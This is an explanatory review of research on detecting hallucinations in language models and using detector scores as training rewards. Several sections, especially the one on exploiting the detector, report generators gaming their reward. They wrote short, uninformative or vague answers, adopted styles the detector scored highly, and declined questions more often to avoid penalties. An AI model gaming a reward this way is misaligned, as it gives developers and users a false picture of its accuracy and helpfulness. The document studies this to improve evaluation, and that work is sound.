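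A generator's probabilities may be spread over many names because it hasn't learned who wrote a film, or over many words because a new sentence can begin in many ways. The probabilities can look the same in both cases, so Chang and colleagues distinguish them by comparing models of different sizes. Larger models are less uncertain about the screenwriter but about as uncertain as small ones about how the next sentence will begin.

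They trained a model with only 70 million parameters to predict this pattern from the preceding text. It estimates the entropy e of the generator's next-word probabilities (how widely they are spread) and the entropy z that an infinitely large model would have. The difference between them is the uncertainty that more knowledge would remove, and it sets the threshold:

p = exp(−(e − z) / T)

The developer sets T. Suppose e and T are both 2. If z is 0.5 for the screenwriter, p is 0.47, so only the most probable names remain. If z is 1.8 for the new sentence, p is 0.90, and the generator has a wide choice of words.

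Chang and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B, an openly available model, continue true and false sentences from FEVER, then used a program to compare the continuations with Wikipedia. REAL sampling produced more factual text than ordinary top-p sampling at the same level of variety.

Human ratings support this only weakly. Two workers compared continuations for each of 100 prompts. They rated REAL sampling more factual in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, a difference that the researchers don't mark as significant. They rated it more informative in 26% and less informative in 23%, so there is no sign that its text was more factual because it contained less information.

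Adding contrastive decoding, which favours words to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small one does, gave a clearer win over top-p sampling, by 35.5% to 21.5%. But contrastive decoding alone also beat top-p sampling, by 31% to 19.5%. When workers compared the combination directly with contrastive decoding alone, they favoured the combination on factuality by only 23.5% to 23%.

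REAL sampling also can't correct a mistake to which the generator assigns the highest probability. If the generator's most probable year for William Crookes's death is "1905", which is wrong, lowering p makes "1905" more likely. The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes that the most probable words are correct.

### Stopping at an invented name

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the generator writes them. They had models write long answers to thousands of factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it supported or not. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged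 items.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. That probe adds small trainable components that alter the generator slightly, although a penalty during training can keep the generator's output close to the original. A simpler probe that leaves the generator unchanged reached 0.87.

The researchers then used the probe to interrupt Llama as it answered the short factual questions in SimpleQA. As soon as any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer and abstained. Without the probe, Llama attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy on the attempted questions but reduced the number of attempts.

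Stopping an answer early is another way of withholding it. It can prevent a false answer but can't produce a correct one, so it can't increase the number of correct answers. Obeso and colleagues report that reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removes about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for users who expect both accuracy and help. By their figures, Llama answered fewer than 24% of all the questions correctly before any were stopped, so losing half would leave fewer than 12%.

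Stopping would work even less well for long answers. The best probe finds about 70% of invented names and dates at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. If false alarms were independent, an answer with ten correct names and dates would have a 65% chance of being cut off by at least one false alarm. The probe may also miss errors that connect real names falsely, such as a false claim that a real scientist was elected to a real academy.

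For long answers, a developer could instead highlight the doubtful names and let the generator finish. Readers would still get all the correct information but would have to check the highlighted names themselves.

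## Does training a generator with a detector make its text more factual?

Filtering and rewriting change what users read, but the generator goes on making the same errors. Retraining it with a detector might reduce the errors themselves. Developers could train the generator to recognise false statements, hoping it will then write fewer of them, but there is little evidence about whether this works. They could also use the detector's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. This has reduced errors in several experiments, and in the best-documented one the generator did so mainly by leaving out claims it would have got wrong.

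### Why poor recognition means more errors

The inequality by Kalai and colleagues links a generator's error rate, err, to the error rate of a classifier, err_c, built from the same generator:

err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of errors. The classifier accepts a text if the generator assigns it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the classifier's test examples are valid texts drawn from the training data, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, and it handles accepted errors and rejected valid texts separately.

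1. The classifier may accept an error. Each such mistake adds 1/|E| to 2 · err_c. But the classifier only accepts the text because the generator gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds even more than that to err.
2. The classifier may reject valid texts. If these make up a share b of the training data, they add b to 2 · err_c. The term δ is the difference between the share of rejected texts in the training data and in the generator's output, so at least b − δ of the output consists of rejected texts. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, must be errors.

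Adding the two parts gives the inequality. For example, suppose a generator has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The classifier is wrong on the valid half of its test, so err_c is 0.5, and δ is 0. The inequality implies that the generator is wrong at least 99.7% of the time, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

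Kalai and colleagues also show that facts appearing only once in the training data cause this problem. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Practice at labelling statements true or false wouldn't supply the missing birthdays. At best, it would teach the generator to decline such questions.

The result can apply to factuality because the researcher can choose what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory instead defined a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true.

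### Why better recognition may not cure them

The inequality gives a minimum for the generator's error rate but no maximum. Suppose a generator gives the right birthday a probability of 10% and divides the other 90% equally among the 364 wrong dates. Each wrong date then has a probability of about 0.25%, which is below the threshold of 0.27%, while the right date is far above it. The classifier therefore makes no mistakes, even though the generator produces a wrong date 90% of the time.

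This generator is badly calibrated, with a δ of 0.9. When err_c is zero, err can't be larger than δ, so a generator with perfect recognition and good calibration would make few errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Later training can change this, and they reprint OpenAI measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

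A poorly calibrated generator can also have a low error rate. For example, a generator that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, even if its probabilities do a poor job of separating true answers from false ones.

The proof also concerns the generator's own probabilities, not a trained detector. A model fine-tuned on HaluEval learns to write "yes" or "no" after reading an answer. This doesn't necessarily change how likely the model is to write that answer itself, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

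### Tests of transfer

A direct test would fine-tune a generator on a detection dataset and compare how factual its answers are before and after. Such tests are hard to find, and the closest ones measure something slightly different.

*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes fine-tuning a language model to label claims true or false. The training changes only a small, detachable set of weights, so the original model remains available for other tasks. Users would write with that original model, which does not benefit from the detection training.

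*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) retrains the generator to make its errors easier to detect. Semantic entropy misses an error if the generator repeats it every time, as when it always gives 1905 as the year William Crookes died. The training encourages more varied answers, so the generator might give several different wrong years instead. The detector would then flag the error, but the answers would still be wrong.

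Hal-Eval added false image captions to a vision-language model's training data, which improved the model's score on another hallucination test. But the data also paired each false caption with a correct one, and the model may have learned mostly from the correct captions.

The most suggestive result comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). The study trained Gemma 3 12B, an openly available Google model, to keep, retract or correct claims in its own answers that a detector had flagged. The reward depended only on how well it did this. After training, its ordinary answers contained 10% fewer hallucinations, even when nothing interrupted or corrected them, so practice at repairing errors apparently carried over to writing. But because the detector had already found the doubtful claims, Gemma got less practice at recognising errors than at responding to warnings.

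### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Some researchers treat a recognition test as a measure of generation. Li and Ng (2025) report in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that models trained to reason at length before answering hallucinate much more than ordinary models. In one of their three tests, which uses HaluEval's questions, the model must choose between a true answer and a false one, and Li and Ng count every wrong choice as a hallucination. DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly 70.6% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 51.8%. This suggests that R1 was worse at recognising false answers, but not that it wrote more of them.

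Some of the scores are doubtful even as measures of recognition. Random guessing would score 50%, but QwQ-32B scored 29.6% and a small model trained on R1's reasoning scored 11.6%. Many of their replies were probably incomplete or in the wrong format, as was probably also true when Alpaca scored 6.7% in HaluEval's original tests.

The other two tests do measure generation. On TruthfulQA, 45.2% of R1's answers were truthful, compared with 53.0% of V3's. On HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese, the figures were 51.1% and 59.1%. This is some evidence that R1 wrote more falsehoods than V3. But in the same table, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so the pattern doesn't hold for every reasoning model. The comparison covers only models from early 2025 or earlier.

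### Using a detector's score as a reward

With a detector as the source of the reward, a typical training loop has five steps:

1. The generator writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The detector scores each answer.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average, then divides the difference by the standard deviation.
4. It makes the above-average answers more probable and the others less probable.
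5. The updated generator writes new answers, and the loop starts again.

Suppose two of eight answers pass the detector and score 1, and the other six score 0. Subtracting the average (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives the passing answers +1.7 and the others −0.6. If all eight fail, their scores are equal and the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

The program also subtracts a penalty, β · D, where D measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The developer sets β, and a lower value lets the generator change more to get a better score from the detector.

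Earlier methods used comparisons prepared in advance. FactTune (Tian and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator on pairs of answers to prefer the more factual one. For vision-language models, researchers built a reward from M-HalDetect's labelled image descriptions. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues tried the paired-answer approach on Qwen3 8B, an openly available reasoning model. The share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 53.4%. They think the gain was limited because even the preferred answers contained errors and the pairs stayed the same while the generator changed.

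Four newer experiments use a detector during the loop:

| Method | Generator | Detector that supplies the reward | Compared with | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | Qwen3 4B and 8B | Qwen3-32B, with web pages | Original model, fine-tuning, paired answers, two other rewards | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini; an answer key for GPQA |
| HARPO | Five Qwen models, 1.7B to 8B | Qwen3 4B trained on RAGTruth | Original models; for one, other rewards | The same detector |
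| Features as Rewards | Gemma 3 12B | Probes on the original Gemma | Original model, with and without monitoring | Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also labelled the probes' training data |
| FSPO | Two Qwen2.5 7B models and Llama 3.1 8B | HHEM-2.1, a small classifier | Original models; for one, training without the detector | GPT-based judges for two tests, an answer key for HaluEval |

Binary RAR provides the strongest evidence of the four because it is the only one that evaluates its long answers with a model from a different family and compares its reward with several others.

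### An all-or-nothing reward

For binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), Chen and colleagues took prompts from real chatbot conversations and stored up to ten web pages for each one. During training, Qwen3-32B compared each answer with passages from those pages. An answer scored 0 if the passages contradicted anything in it and 1 otherwise, so a long biography scored 0 whether it had one contradicted date or ten.

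The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's share of false claims in long answers and its share of wrong answers to short questions, each averaged over two tests.

| Training | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| Paired answers | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Reward for the share of supported claims (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% |
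| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% |

Binary RAR cut the error rate in long answers by 39.3%, according to the abstract, which is only slightly more than VeriScore did. Its advantage is much greater on short answers. The reward for general quality raised the error rate in long answers, so reinforcement learning by itself doesn't explain the improvement.

The abstract also reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on the two short-answer tests, but these are differences in percentage points. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, which asks about facts of varying popularity, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

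### Rewards from RAGTruth, probes and evidence

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on RAGTruth's summaries and answers to questions. The detector reads the source and the generator's response, then marks unsupported spans. A response without marked spans scores 1, and any other response receives a penalty equal to the marked share of its length. A second reward, for good writing, applies only if the detector finds no errors. Creative-writing prompts make up 95% of the generator's training prompts at the start and 5% at the end.

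Among the 831 summaries by Qwen3 4B, the share labelled hallucinated fell from 7.34% to 1.08%. But these labels came from the same detector that provided the reward, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran each experiment only once.

The experiments could also have tested directly whether training a model to find errors makes its own summaries more faithful. The detector was trained from Qwen3 4B, one of the models used as a generator, so its summaries could be compared with the original model's. The main results don't include that comparison.

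For *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues trained probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had checked Gemma's claims by searching the web. Some probes find doubtful claims. Others predict whether Gemma's retraction or correction resolves the error, and these predictions serve as the reward. The researchers estimate that calculating the rewards for 300 training steps cost $3,818, compared with about $344,000 if Gemini had judged every response.

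The reported 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the whole system, which keeps monitoring Gemma after training and chooses the best of 32 proposed repairs. Changes in Gemma's ordinary writing account for 10 percentage points. Inserting repairs while Gemma is still writing makes the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounts for another 35 points, and the repairs themselves account for 13. With the same monitoring and inserted repairs, the original Gemma reduced hallucinations by roughly 30% without retraining.

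Li and Ng designed FSPO to reduce false statements during reasoning. The detector HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average score to a reward for the right final answer. A sentence that contradicts the passages becomes less probable even when the final answer is right.

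For one Qwen2.5 model, truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA. The detector may not account for all of the gain, because training also included 8,000 mathematics problems and rewarded right answers. Li and Ng also trained a version without the detector's score, and it did worse. But they report that comparison only for mathematics and HaluEval's questions, which don't measure how often the model writes falsehoods in ordinary answers.

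### Did the answers just get shorter?

Training Qwen3 8B with Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims in the biographies it wrote from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed, falling from 8.8 to 8.6, while false claims fell from about 21 to 5.

Cutting claims at random would have left about four correct ones, so the generator was clearly selective about which claims it cut. Readers get almost as much correct information as before with far fewer errors, so the share of claims that are true is much higher.

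Gemma's improvement in ordinary writing can't be due to making fewer claims, because its answers averaged 63.6 claims before training and 63.4 after. When the system inserted repairs, the average fell to 59.1, which could explain a small part of the larger improvement in that setting.

Length is more of a concern with HARPO. When Yu and colleagues used only the hallucination reward, responses quickly became shorter and more cautious. When they added the writing reward, responses grew longer and then levelled off. The published rates count faulty responses, not correct claims, so they don't measure how much information a typical summary lost or gained.

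### Did the generator refuse more often?

Binary RAR reduced errors on short questions entirely by making the generator decline to answer more often. The table's shares of right answers and its "before" shares of refusals are calculated from published error rates and accuracies.

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA | After | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
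| GPQA | Before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA | After | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

About 95% of the additional refusals on PopQA replaced wrong answers, whereas random refusals would have done so 78% of the time. On GPQA, the figures were about 83% and 51%. When the generator had to answer every question, its accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% versus 20.2% on PopQA, and 48.8% versus 48.2% on GPQA). Training therefore made the generator better at choosing when to answer, but did not improve its knowledge of the facts.

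That choice depends on the reward for refusing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, so guessing is always the better strategy. Binary RAR gives refusals the same reward as right answers, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever an answer might be wrong. Only the penalty for departing from the original model discourages the generator from refusing in all these cases.

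Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that could also serve as a reward. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. A developer could choose t to suit the use, such as a higher value for medical questions than for trivia.

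Refusals may also explain part of FSPO's gain on TruthfulQA, where a refusal counts as truthful. Li and Ng report the share of truthful answers but not the share that were also informative.

### Less useful text and losses in other skills

A generator can also avoid errors by writing vague statements. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with VeriScore, which rewards the share of claims that have support, the model learned to give general, superficial statements and to add true but irrelevant facts. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the quality of chatbot answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With Binary RAR, the score fell only to 53.9.

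With Binary RAR, the average score on ten tests of other skills, including mathematics, programming and following instructions, rose from 61.6 to 62.2 for the larger model and fell from 58.7 to 58.2 for the smaller one. The researchers had a rule to stop training if any of these scores dropped by more than 10%. The rule is sensible, but it means they used the same tests to limit the loss of other skills and to report how small it was.

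HARPO's results show a sharper conflict. These are the scores for Qwen3 4B, with the detector's own judgements in the second column:

| Reward | Summaries with hallucinations | Creative writing | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Hallucination only | 0.72% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two | 3.73% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

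Training only against hallucination roughly halved both of the other scores. A developer who measured only hallucination would have chosen that version. HARPO avoided the loss by also rewarding good writing, but this doesn't mean that faithfulness itself improved the writing.

Gemma kept most of its other skills. Nine of ten scores changed by no more than about a point, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained version 50.9% of the time, so the trained answers were apparently about as good overall. A rarer side effect was that Gemma's text sometimes broke down after several inserted repairs.

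### Did the generator learn to exploit the detector?

A detector's mistakes matter more in training than in filtering, because training makes the generator more likely to produce every kind of answer the detector accepts, including false ones.

Binary RAR gave the generator an opportunity of this kind because the detector looked only for contradictions. The generator could have invented details too obscure for the stored web pages to mention. But GPT-4.1-mini, which later judged the long answers, required support for each claim and would have counted most such details as false. Since the measured error rate fell sharply, the generator probably didn't invent many of them.

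In one comparison, when β was 0.001, the generator exploited the reward in another way, by writing very short, uninformative answers that gave the detector little to contradict. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. When Chen and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail verdict with a score from 0 to 10, the generator learned to write in styles that the detector scored highly. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward didn't remove its problems, so Binary RAR's success isn't only due to its being binary. Binary RAR also judges the answer as a whole instead of splitting it into claims.

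HARPO's published rates can't rule out that the generator learned to exploit the detector. On RAGTruth's summaries, the detector found only 61% of the responses with errors. If it did equally well on the 831 test summaries and raised no false alarms, the 61 summaries it flagged before training imply about 100 faulty ones, 39 of which it missed. If the reported 85% reduction applied only to errors the detector could find, about 48 faulty summaries would remain after training, and the true reduction would be roughly half. It would be smaller still if the generator learned to make errors that the detector misses. Human judgements of a sample of the summaries would settle this.

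Prasad and colleagues calculated the reward from the original Gemma's activations as it read the new text, so the trained model couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to use wording that the probes scored too highly. Later checks with Gemini could reveal this, but not where the probes had learned Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues also audited results by hand and think that using the original model's activations prevented exploitation, though they acknowledge that more training could change that.

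### How to isolate the effect of detector quality

None of these experiments shows how much a better detector would help, because none changes only the detector's accuracy. The comparison between Binary RAR and VeriScore comes close, but both use Qwen3-32B to check facts, so it shows the effect of turning similar judgements into different rewards.

Detector errors don't always prevent learning. Suppose the detector catches a share R of false answers and wrongly flags a share F of true ones, and passing earns 1 point. A true answer earns 1 − F on average and a false one earns 1 − R, so the advantage of being true is

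(1 − F) − (1 − R) = R − F

With R at 80% and F at 10%, the advantage is 0.7. This is weaker than the 1.0 from a perfect detector but still favours true answers. If the detector's mistakes are random, more training may make up for some of the difference.

Consistent mistakes are more harmful. If the same detector catches only 5% of wrong dates but flags 10% of correct ones, the advantage for dates is −0.05, and training slightly favours wrong dates. This could go unnoticed in the detector's average score if it does well on everything else.

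A good experiment would therefore train copies of one generator on the same prompts, for the same number of steps and with the same β, using different versions of one detector:

- the detector with its normal verdicts
- the detector with 15% or 30% of its verdicts reversed at random
- a version that never flags wrong dates but does as well as one of the randomly altered versions overall
- a control that passes answers at random, at the same rate as the normal detector

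Each version would need several training runs, since a single run may be unusually good or bad. People who don't know which detector was used would then check the answers against outside sources, counting true claims, false claims and refusals separately. The researchers should also test the generators with refusals forbidden.

If generators trained with more accurate detectors made fewer false claims and as many true ones, detector quality would be the likely cause. If the control improved just as much, the cause would have to be something else in the training. If training with the detector version that never flags wrong dates produced more wrong dates than training with the randomly altered version of the same overall accuracy, developers would need to know which errors a detector misses, as well as how many, before using it as a reward.
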